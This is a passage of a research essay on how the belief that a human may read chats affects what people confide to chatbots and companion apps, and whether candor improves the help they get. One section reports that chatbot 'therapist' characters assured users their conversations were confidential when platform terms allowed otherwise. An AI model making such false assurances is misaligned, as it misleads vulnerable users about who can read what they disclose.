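In their other study, all participants believed that their partner was human. When the questions were personal, participants used slightly more words about themselves, their feelings and other people if PaLM 2 had written the partner's answers. The answers it wrote for invented students were more revealing than those of real students, and participants seem to have responded in kind. How much a user tells a chatbot may therefore depend on how the chatbot talks as well as on who else might be reading.

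*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a much smaller group. Participants talked to the same chatbot twice, once under the name "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", supposedly a human research assistant. They disclosed more to Sam, although their answers to D12 were more emotional. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) adds that the study had only 22 participants and the topics were fairly neutral. Most participants also suspected that Sam was a chatbot, and Gratch and colleagues would have excluded them for that. The label therefore affected how much people disclosed even though most of them doubted it.

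In *Human or not* (2025), 126 people chatted for half an hour with trained research assistants. Some believed they were chatting with a bot. Those who believed their partner was human reported a better relationship, but the experiment was about political talk and wasn't designed to measure disclosure.

These studies mostly measured the length of answers, feelings of closeness and words on personal themes, which are not the same as candor. A student can write two hundred words about her goals without mentioning that she had an abortion. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone who had mental health problems or was in therapy, which ruled out many of the people who might most want a listener that can't judge them.

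The findings are also easier to reconcile if we consider both effects of a human listener. People have a reason to make an effort because he might understand and reply, but they also have a reason to hide things because he might judge them. The first reason probably matters more on harmless topics, while the second may matter more on shameful ones, as it seems to have done in California.

An employee who reads flagged conversations judges the user but never answers, so the user gets no company or sympathy in exchange for the exposure. The experiments in which people wrote more to a supposed human are therefore a reason to offer users human listeners, but provide little support for human review. They also suggest that a silent reader may do more harm than the puppet story implies, because the imaginary colleague at least took part in the conversation.

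To test the effect of human review more cleanly, researchers would tell all participants that they are talking to a chatbot and vary only whether staff might read the conversation afterward. Experiments with promises of privacy or deletion come closer to this design.

### Faces on the screen

If people hold back because they feel judged, a machine that looks human might make them feel judged even when they know it is a machine. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment by Lee Sproull and others in which people answered a computer "counselor". They revealed less to a talking face than to plain text, and liked the face less. But in an unpublished study that Kiesler worked on, a small on-screen picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer did.

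The effect of a face may also change with time. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2013 dissertation by Laura Vardoulakis, who followed patients as they used a health system repeatedly. Patients who dealt with a virtual human increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while patients who used a text-based system did so less and less. Almost every other experiment on this question lasted a single session, so we can't infer from them how candid somebody will be after a year of nightly conversations.

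In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) expected a human face to reduce disclosure, as several earlier studies had found. They gave 178 people a text chatbot with either a stylized photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or no picture. The human face did not reduce disclosure. When the chatbot asked about their greatest fear, people who saw the woman wrote more and revealed more than people in the other two groups. The other three open questions showed no such difference, and the study made many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance.

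Another finding by Stock and colleagues looks like impression management, though they count it as disclosure. People who saw the woman reported offering a stranger a seat more often than people who saw no picture did. Since the researchers assigned the pictures at random, the two groups had probably offered seats about equally often. A human face may encourage people both to confide and to try to look good.

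Being seen may matter more to shy people than being heard. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (Kang and Gratch, 2010), 108 people answered ten intimate questions, including what they felt most guilty about and their most common sexual fantasy. A third saw ordinary video of the interviewer, a third saw video blurred into outlines, and a third saw an animated character. Among those who talked to the character, the more socially anxious people disclosed more. The two video groups showed no clear link between anxiety and disclosure.

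Kang and Gratch told everyone in the animated group that another participant was controlling the character. So the anxious people opened up while believing that a stranger could hear every word but saw only a cartoon of them. That is some evidence against the view that any human audience silences vulnerable people, and it suggests that a reader who doesn't know their identity may inhibit them less. The evidence is weak, though, because each group had 36 people, and a link that is significant in one small group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

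Most general-purpose chatbots are used mainly through text, and on this evidence that is probably good for candor. Companion apps that give their characters faces may lose a little of that advantage, though they may gain some rapport in exchange.

### How large an effect?

There is still little research on disclosure to AI. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a meta-analysis of what affects disclosure in health care, started from 2,197 citations and included 21 quantitative studies. The California experiment remains the most direct evidence here on whether it matters that a person is watching, but it is a single study with 145 usable participants.

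Its corrected effects, 0.39 for fear and 0.33 for impression management, are modest. The survey research gives a similar range, from 0.20 when a computer replaces paper to 0.62 when it replaces a live interviewer, but the upper figure includes other effects of an interviewer's presence. For a user who thinks an unknown employee might read a chat later, an effect between 0.2 and 0.4 is a reasonable guess. The effect could be close to zero for people who never think about the employee, and much larger for people who have something to lose.

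An effect of that size would hardly change ordinary conversation, but it could matter a great deal for rare confessions. Suppose people's willingness to confess follows a bell curve, and believing that a person is reading shifts the whole curve down by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. If 50 in 100 people would otherwise have admitted something mildly embarrassing, between 34 and 42 still would. If only 10 in 100 would otherwise have admitted something they were deeply ashamed of, between 5 and 7 still would, so about a third to a half of them would stay silent.

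## What users of chatbots and companion apps confide, and what they believe about who reads it

The estimate that a human reader might prevent a third to a half of rare confessions comes from experiments in which a researcher told people who was listening. No one tells people this when they use a chatbot at home. The company stores what they type under their accounts and mentions possible readers in a policy that most of them have probably never opened. The effect could be weaker than in the laboratory, because users have forgotten about the reader or never knew of one. It could also be stronger, because users may fear being reported to the police, which wasn't a risk in the laboratory.

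### What people type

Intimate conversations make up a small share of general-purpose chatbot use. In 2025 Anthropic ran Clio on about 4.5 million conversations with Claude and classed 2.9 percent as emotional, a category that covered personal advice, counseling, companionship and romantic role-play. A study of ChatGPT that OpenAI published with outside economists the same year found that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny percentage can represent a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week wrote something that explicitly suggested suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

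Counts of conversation topics miss the personal details people reveal while asking for help with something else. In a 2024 analysis of WildChat conversations, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying details in 48 percent of translation requests. Users also described their sexual preferences and drug habits. They had agreed to let researchers collect and share their chats in return for free access, so some people evidently confide even when told that strangers may read what they write. But WildChat didn't require an account, and anyone who objected to sharing their chats could use another service.

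Surveys find more confiding than the topic counts might suggest, because a user who has confided even once can answer yes. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Nearly half had discussed their health with it and over a third their finances, although 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. In a survey by DuckDuckGo (2026), a search company that markets itself on privacy, one in three AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from people in their lives. In *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, from the marketing site Exploding Topics, 52 percent said they had told AI something they would not tell a human. More people said yes to that question even though it sounds stricter than DuckDuckGo's, so both figures should be treated as rough.

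These numbers describe what people said, whatever they believed about who would read it. To learn whether those beliefs affected what they said, researchers have mostly asked users to explain their behavior.

### Private from friends, visible to the company

*Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. It uses the communication scholar Philipp Masur's distinction between horizontal and vertical privacy. Horizontal privacy is privacy from other individuals, such as a sister who might gossip. Vertical privacy is privacy from institutions, such as the company that stores the conversation or a government that demands it.

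On social media, sharing something with a friend is easy to tell apart from sharing it with the platform, because the two are different parties. In a companion app, the character a user confides in is a product of the company that keeps the record, so whatever the user tells the character also goes to the company.

The users felt very safe from having their secrets repeated to people they knew, as a human friend might do. One said of her Replika that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Several participants were more willing to seek support from the app than from people they knew, and some told it about their mental health or their families' troubles.

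Users were less trusting of the company that ran the app. One worried more about the company than about the technology, and assumed that it kept copies of deleted chats. Some trusted the company, and some had given up worrying. Several were more afraid that the company would lose their conversations than that it would keep too many, because the shared history made the companion feel like someone who knew them.

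Chiu and Foote note that earlier research generally found people more concerned about other individuals than about institutions. A friend's disapproval is immediate and visible, whereas a company that stores a confession usually does nothing the user can see. A companion character also gives the user somebody to trust instead of the company. One man was happy for his companion to share his disclosures "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with". Another participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed to him like a "very intelligent box", although both products belong to companies that store conversations.

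The participants had some fondness for the apps. Chiu and Foote recruited them through a paid research site and Reddit's official Replika forum. They deliberately included a few users who had never shared anything private, but 15 interviews can't show how common each attitude is.

An employee who reviews flagged chats falls partly on both sides of Masur's distinction, because he works for the institution but is also a person who can be shocked or amused. Most users will never meet him, so his opinion has little effect on them. But if the company refers a chat to the police and they visit the user, the family and neighbors may learn what the user said. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues described "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse" when confiding in a chatbot. If by "recourse" he meant consequences, he was reasonable to think the software wouldn't judge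 him, but mistaken to think the company that runs it couldn't act on what he said.

### Telling the secret and hiding the name

When users of companion apps withhold something, it is usually information that identifies them. Chiu and Foote's participants left out full names, photographs and social security numbers, and some invented names or signed up with a spare email address. One considered text safe because she thought nobody could trace it to her, whereas a company could trace a face. Users who withhold these details still get most of the benefit of candor, since a companion can respond to a story about an affair without knowing the husband's surname.

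Anonymity protects users less than they may think. The company usually has an email address, and often payment details and an IP address. The details of a user's story can also identify them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with a chatbot. They told Claude to treat personal information as private and stay vague about anything that felt too sensitive. From one conversation, a second model could recover between 33 and 41 percent of a profile of 21 facts, such as age, occupation and severity of depression. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed something sensitive about the person's mental health.

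Claude played these users with the whole profile in its instructions, so it may have revealed more than a wary person would, though Wang and colleagues found a comparable amount of disclosure overall in real counseling transcripts. The facts revealed are also not enough to identify someone, so leaving out a name still helps if an outsider gets hold of the transcript. It gives little protection from a company that can look up the account.

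People who use chatbots for mental health have more to hide, and in interviews they describe being both unusually candid and unusually cautious with chatbots. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who said they had been diagnosed with a condition such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. One felt able to tell ChatGPT things he had withheld from his therapist, because it wouldn't judge him. Another could discuss sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot but found it difficult to raise even with a doctor.

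The interviewers asked about privacy and were surprised that participants had little to say about it. Those who did comment treated it as their own responsibility. One man removed identifying details before sharing documents. Another advised telling ChatGPT only things that are "socially acceptable", but the same man said he told it thoughts he wouldn't want to tell anyone. People's stated rules for confiding are evidently a poor guide to what they type.

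Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024), in *The Typing Cure*, found that 21 users in several countries were divided on the question. One man discussed his erectile dysfunction with ChatGPT, and a woman her thoughts of revenge. João (a pseudonym), a Brazilian, had stopped opening up after a therapist passed on his secrets. He liked chatbots because they "never tell your secrets", and he pointed out that a therapist who heard about a crime might call the police. OpenAI confirmed in August 2025 that it might also call them.

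A participant called Ashwini drew the opposite conclusion. She would tell ChatGPT that she felt overwhelmed, but she kept more personal matters to herself. She feared that if she ever held a public position, someone might find her chat logs and stigmatize her for having harmed herself. She is the clearest example in these interviews of someone who avoids a subject she might need help with because she fears someone will read what she writes. She imagined that reader as a stranger who had got hold of her chats years later, perhaps a journalist or an enemy. A promise to delete the conversation might therefore reassure her, if she believed it, but a promise that OpenAI's staff would never look at it wouldn't.

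### What users know about readers

Users can only respond to human review if they know about it, and many don't. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) asked people in June about six facts, including that employees can review chats and that courts can demand them. Forty-three percent knew none of the six, so at most 57 percent knew that employees can review chats. Only a quarter knew that the government could subpoena chats, and 53 percent were unaware or unsure that companies use conversations for training. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* reports that six leading American developers do so.

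Regular use doesn't seem to teach people how companies may handle their chats. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, about a third of self-described active users also knew none of the facts. When the survey explained these practices, 58 percent said they were uncomfortable, CyberInsider reports. DuckDuckGo has an obvious interest in that answer, and people can easily report discomfort in a survey without acting on it.

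In the survey by Exploding Topics, 40 percent of users suspected that companies might save or review their conversations. The question combined storage with reading, so the share who imagine a person reading is presumably lower. About two-thirds said they would not use AI less because of privacy, though they might be more careful. Candor depends on whether they are more careful, which a count of users can't detect.

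People can be wary of chatbots without knowing how companies handle their data. The 300 ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* doubted, on average, that their conversations would stay private. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, even though they were all unsure what companies did with their data. A record of such questions could be legally dangerous in some states. Fifteen of the women thought that a company would probably keep copies of what they deleted, and 17 thought that their conversations went mainly to the company, for purposes that included training and moderation.

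Knowing more didn't reliably make people careful, either. Vecchione and colleagues charted participants' knowledge against their concern and found that some of the best informed were not especially worried. One reasoned that companies would use her data regardless, so she might as well get something out of it. Others used temporary chats, or switched from ChatGPT to Claude because they thought Anthropic protected privacy better, though switching companies doesn't necessarily mean confiding less.

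These findings are consistent with human review having a weaker effect on candor in daily life than in the laboratory, but they can't establish this. Nearly all the people in the interview studies already confided in chatbots, so the studies miss people who were put off by the thought that someone might read their conversations. The surveys covered privacy in general. Respondents who hold back may be worried about hackers, advertisers or a spouse who knows their password, so we can't use the surveys to estimate the effect of staff review.

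News about monitoring might have supplied better evidence. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, when its referral policy made headlines, and 800 million in October. But these counts don't show whether users became less candid, because someone can keep asking for recipes and stop mentioning their drinking. The Florida arrest in September 2026 raises the same problem, and researchers have had less time to study it.

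The legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured this kind of change on Wikipedia, where views of articles on subjects related to terrorism fell abruptly after Edward Snowden exposed American mass surveillance in June 2013. He used page views that Wikipedia publishes, whereas only the companies have the equivalent records for chatbots. Anthropic could use Clio to compare how often people discussed violent thoughts or self-harm in the weeks before and after an arrest, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison.

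### Experiments that changed what users were told

Without those records, researchers have to set up the comparison themselves. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two days. For 63 of them it introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation. For the other 64 it was a companion who would remember and get to know them, and on the second day it displayed the first day's chat. On one day it asked about hobbies. On the other it asked about loneliness and broken relationships, with these results:

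| Answers to the emotional questions | Chatbot that forgets | Chatbot that remembers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 5.54 | Yes |
| Self-rated honesty (1 to 7) | 6.61 | 6.39 | No |
| Words written | 86.3 | 73.1 | No |

People felt more comfortable with the chatbot that forgot, but only if the emotional questions came on the first day. When they had chatted about hobbies first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and they enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the chatbot that remembered.

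The study's null results are compatible with no effect on what people say, but also with the effect that opponents of human review predict. Participants rated their own honesty, and almost everyone scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The gaps in word count and comfort, about 0.29 and 0.37 standard deviations, are both within the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that the laboratory work suggests for an unseen reader. With about 63 people in each group, an experiment has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

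It also tested horizontal privacy more than vertical, because "I won't remember" is a statement about the conversation partner. A user could believe it and still assume that somebody at the company or the university had a copy. The two chatbots also differed in friendliness, in what they claimed to offer and in what they displayed, so Cox and colleagues can't attribute the extra comfort to forgetting alone.

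Letting people edit a chatbot transcript before submitting it had no detectable effect on how much they said. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including uses they had hidden. A control group of 66 submitted their answers without editing them. Two other groups, of 62 and 60 people, knew from the start that they could edit the transcript first, and the group of 60 also had software that pointed out identifying details and offered vaguer replacements. The median message was 14 words long in all three groups, and reported comfort didn't differ significantly. However, the subject was only mildly embarrassing, and the researchers received a transcript from everyone.

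People who edited their transcripts with the software's help submitted 0.107 identifying details per message, compared with 0.247 in the control group. People who edited unaided submitted 0.259, slightly more than if they had not edited, because some added information. Yet the two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, at 4.08 and 3.92 out of 5, so being able to edit was enough to make people feel in control whether or not it protected them.

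There seems to be no published experiment that told some ordinary chatbot users that an employee might review their conversation, told others that nobody would, and compared what the two groups said. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 people in each group. For rare confessions, they would need about 720 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 10 confessions per 100 people to 6. OpenAI could easily run a study of that size, though it would be large for a university.

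Google has already shown users something like the necessary warning. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), a user of Bard (now Gemini) recalls a notice that human reviewers process conversations. The user advises others not to enter anything private. Other users complained that ChatGPT had no similar warning. The Bard user's advice is one person's reaction to a notice, but it is what the laboratory studies would lead us to expect.

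To be honest with participants, an experiment that tells them nobody will read their chats must also ensure that nobody does. Cox and colleagues told participants that the forgetful chatbot would not retain their conversations, but the system logged every message for debugging and word counts. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers did not look at what people had written. Still, those participants felt more comfortable partly because they had been told, falsely, that their conversations would not be kept.

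### Candor that rests on a mistake

A chatbot company has the same opportunity on a larger scale. If candor depends only on what users believe, the company can read their conversations and still receive what they say only when they think they are alone, as long as they keep thinking so. It gets franker training material and more devoted customers, and its safety staff see more of the threats. The company can do this without lying if it discloses the practice in a sentence of its privacy policy that few people read.

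There is a case for not correcting users who believe that nobody reads their conversations. Staff never open most conversations, so these users are usually right, and they may ask for help that they would be too ashamed to request if they thought someone was reading. A prominent warning would frighten thousands of them in order to inform the few whose chats a reviewer will open.

But those few people have the most at stake, and they never agreed to take the risk on everyone else's behalf. The mistake can also hurt them in court. Judge Rakoff counted Anthropic's privacy policy against Bradley Heppner without needing to show that Heppner had read it. A company can thus benefit both when users overlook its policy and speak freely and when a court holds them to it. Therapists normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, even though some patients will then say less. The Supreme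 Court's reasoning in *Jaffee* supports this practice, because the Court wanted patients to know before speaking whether their words would stay private.

*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a study comparing the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The study found that users expect more confidentiality than they get, including when it comes to review by human annotators. A chatbot's empty text box and kind replies encourage intimacy every time someone opens it, while users are shown the policy only once, when they sign up.

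Some chatbots have even promised confidentiality. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. According to the complaint, the characters assured users that their conversations were confidential, although the platforms' terms allowed otherwise. Perhaps no employee wrote those assurances, since a language model playing a therapist will tend to produce what therapists usually say, and therapists usually promise confidentiality. Users have no way of knowing that the promise is part of the role-play.

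That August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, partly over the same contradiction between what chatbots told users and what the companies did with the conversations. In September the FTC requested information from seven companies, including OpenAI, about how their companion chatbots work and how the companies use and share what people confide. The FTC's orders required answers but did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

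In 2023 the FTC required BetterHelp, an online therapy service with human therapists, to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. A chatbot company that falsely promised secrecy could face a similar case. It would be harder to pursue a company that made no such promise but let users assume their conversations were private, because a regulator would have to show that the company's silence misled them.

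Regulators could instead require a notice, but someone would have to decide when to show it. Users can easily forget a notice shown at sign-up by the time it matters. Showing it when someone begins to describe a violent fantasy or an overdose would be the most honest option, but also the most likely to make them stop typing.

A clear notice would at least let people choose whether someone reads their conversations, and some would choose to have a reader. One woman Purohit and Heuer interviewed filtered what she told ChatGPT, leaving out personal details. But she also wished it could pass her real thoughts on to her therapist, so the therapist would know sooner how she was feeling.

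## Does candor make the help better?

If people tell a chatbot less because an employee might read the conversation, they are worse off only if saying more would have improved the help they got. Opponents of human review usually assume it would have. Candor could help in two ways, and the evidence for them is quite different. The chatbot may give better advice because it has more information, or the person may feel better for having said something, whatever the chatbot replies.

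### What patients keep from doctors

Medicine has good evidence on how often people withhold facts that matter. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults online, in one sample with an average age of 36 and another of people aged 50 and over. They asked whether people had ever avoided telling a doctor or nurse any of seven things, such as that they ate badly or had not taken a medicine as instructed. In the younger sample 81 percent had, and in the older sample 61 percent. Those who had withheld something then chose their reasons:

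| Reason for withholding | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to be judged or lectured | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |
| Did not want the provider to tell family | 12.7% | 13.3% |

People chose fear of judgment at least twice as often as worry about the medical record. A chatbot can ease the fear of judgment, though knowing that an employee might read the conversation could bring some of it back. A chatbot doesn't help people who worry about a record, because the company usually keeps one.

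People in poorer health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something, and *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* found the same in one of its two samples of people in potentially life-threatening situations. That fits the claim that the people who most need help are the first to hold back. But sick people also see doctors more often, so they have had more chances to withhold something.

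Levy and colleagues did not follow patients to see whether silence harmed them, but an older British study suggests that diagnosis depends heavily on what patients say. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which doctors first diagnosed 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's own account. For 66 of them, that diagnosis matched the one the doctors finally accepted.

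### A painkiller and six drinks

Suppose a man with a bad back asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen he can take. American labels give a maximum of 4,000 milligrams in 24 hours, and the chatbot may repeat that. If he adds that he has six drinks every night, the chatbot should tell him to ask a doctor or pharmacist before using the drug, because the same labels warn that having three or more drinks a day while taking it can cause severe liver damage. It should also tell him not to simply switch to ibuprofen, because that label warns regular drinkers about stomach bleeding.

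A man's heavy drinking hardly matters if he asks a chatbot how to lift a box. Even if he asks about a painkiller, he may not need to mention his drinking. The chatbot can include the alcohol warning in every answer about the drug, or he can ask what a heavy drinker should do without saying that he is one. A general warning is weaker than a personal one, though, because a man who thinks six drinks is normal may skip a warning meant for heavy drinkers.

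Suppose 100 heavy drinkers ask this question, and only 10 would mention their drinking if they were sure nobody would read the conversation. If the laboratory estimate holds here, 3 to 5 of those 10 would leave out their drinking if they thought somebody might read the conversation, so they would miss a personal warning. The other 90 would not mention it either way, so the chatbot could protect them only by asking about alcohol or warning everyone.

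### Leaving things out without meaning to

In the best-known experiment on incomplete information, which had little to do with shame, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public invented medical scenarios and had some of them consult GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. According to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. That was no better than people did without the models.

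Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, attribute the gap to users' difficulty in supplying the necessary context. This explains only part of the gap, because participants also passed over correct suggestions from the models. The symptoms were fictional, so nobody had a reason to hide them. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs the relevant facts, but a promise of privacy wouldn't help somebody who leaves out a symptom because it seems unimportant.

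Those models date from 2024. In July 2026 Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four physician-written cases. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. In later messages the patient mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped shot and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening result of too little insulin. All three models first suggested home care for an upset stomach, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. Once the patient mentioned the skipped shot, all three recognized the danger.

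The researchers then had another model play the patient and answer only what the chatbot asked. Before the patient volunteered the skipped shot, diabetes came up in one of three conversations. When the researchers told the chatbots to ask questions before giving advice, it came up in none of the three. Each model ran through each case only once per condition, so these counts are illustrative and can't show how often this happens.

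In another case, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". He had given the relevant information, but OpenAI's model misinterpreted "drink" as drinking water and recommended small sips.

Larger tests found similar weaknesses. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases where the right move was sometimes to ask for more information before recommending anything. Even with a prompt to guide them, the models did so only 33.5 percent of the time. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues also describe a test of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down a patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, playing down the symptoms shifted the advice, mostly toward less urgent care. An embarrassed patient who mentions a problem but makes light of it might also be directed to less urgent care.

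Google has tried to fix this by making chatbots ask more questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version trained to seek context. The trained version asked a specific question in 88 percent of its first replies, and the ordinary one in 8 percent. People found the trained version more helpful and better tailored to them, but were no more inclined to choose it for a future question. The study measured satisfaction rather than accuracy, and excluded mental health.

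*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two that followed a structured plan for preparing for a doctor's visit. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 users of Google's health app. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and they rated medical safety about equally high for all three chatbots.

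For most medical questions, then, good questions from the chatbot would probably bring out more missing facts than a promise that no employee will read the conversation. Privacy matters most when the user already knows that a fact is relevant but is ashamed of it, because that user may lie even when asked directly, for example about alcohol.

### Relief

The second benefit doesn't require the chatbot to give any advice. In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people chat online for 25 minutes, some about their feelings and others about facts. The partner was always a person, but half the participants believed it was a chatbot. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, people who confided in the supposed chatbot gained as much, emotionally and otherwise, as those who knew they were confiding in a person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts.

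With about 49 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for either listener. Because a person wrote every reply, the experiment tested the effect of believing that the listener was a chatbot, not the quality of a chatbot's replies.

People can benefit from disclosure even when nobody answers. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* cites Joanne Frattaroli's meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies, which found that people's well-being improved when they disclosed their thoughts. The average effect was small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.075). How people disclose also matters. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people who tried to see a stressful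 event differently as they described it felt less negative emotion than people who expressed their feelings about it. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation.

Chatbots do well when researchers ask people whether they felt heard. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which dealt with verbal harassment, replies from language models averaged 5.43 on this question, compared with 4.15 for human experts and 4.39 for other people. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which the advantage disappeared once participants believed an AI had written the reply, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

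Chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, and most have chosen to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had wanted the AI rated its support as better than a person's. So a lonely user who turns to ChatGPT because no friend is awake may get less from it than these comparisons suggest.

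Before the conversation, participants expected an AI to be less judgmental than a person by 0.71 standard deviations, but more confidential by only 0.17. They seem to have been drawn more by the prospect of less judgment than by confidentiality.

Feeling heard for five minutes is also different from recovering from depression. The best-known trial of recovery, published in March 2025, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Over four weeks, symptoms improved more among people who used it than among people on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved even though staff read their conversations to monitor safety. The trial had no unmonitored version, which might have done better or worse. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) cautions that people use digital treatments much less in ordinary life than in trials.

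*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs some of the researchers. Within ten weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. However, 57 percent of users were in a group that did not respond. The study also had no comparison group. People often start treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved without it.

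Neither study isolates candor from everything else a therapy chatbot does. To do that, researchers would have to get a random group of patients to disclose more, then see whether they recovered faster than the others. The first step is feasible, since people in *Alter egos alter engagement* who took another person's perspective wrote longer and deeper disclosures to a well-being chatbot. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have raised disclosure this way among patients and tracked their recovery.

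### Telling more than the problem needs

Some disclosure exposes people without helping them. Wang (2026), in *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, had 360 people read about an invented dispute with a seller and then one of three replies from an AI legal assistant. The replies gave the same legal advice but ranged from dry to very sympathetic. Participants then wrote what they would add. The average score for unnecessary personal information rose from about 1 after the dry reply to about 6 after the most sympathetic one. The amount of necessary information they gave did not change.

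The warmest reply also included the words "slowly tell me more background", so some of the increase may come from people doing as they were asked. And a family quarrel that is irrelevant to a refund could be important for a counselor to know about. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can make people more candid without getting any information useful to the task.

Anvari and Wehbe (2025), in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*, propose but haven't tested software on the user's device that would detect personal details and prompt users to consider rephrasing them before sending. This might spare people needless exposure, but the prompts could also discourage the man with the bad back from mentioning his drinking.

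### Dependence

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more. That second pattern appeared only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using the app. It was not statistically significant when they used people's descriptions of their relationship with a character instead.

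Unhappy people may simply confide more. Users with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to the characters, and among donated conversations, 18 percent of the highly revealing ones dealt with suicidal thoughts. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether such conversations made anyone feel worse.

The same team therefore followed users for about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. At the end, people who disclosed more to chatbots spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.15), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect, in which one standard deviation more disclosure went with about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being. Disclosure and time with others were also measured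 at the same time, so people may have confided in chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends.

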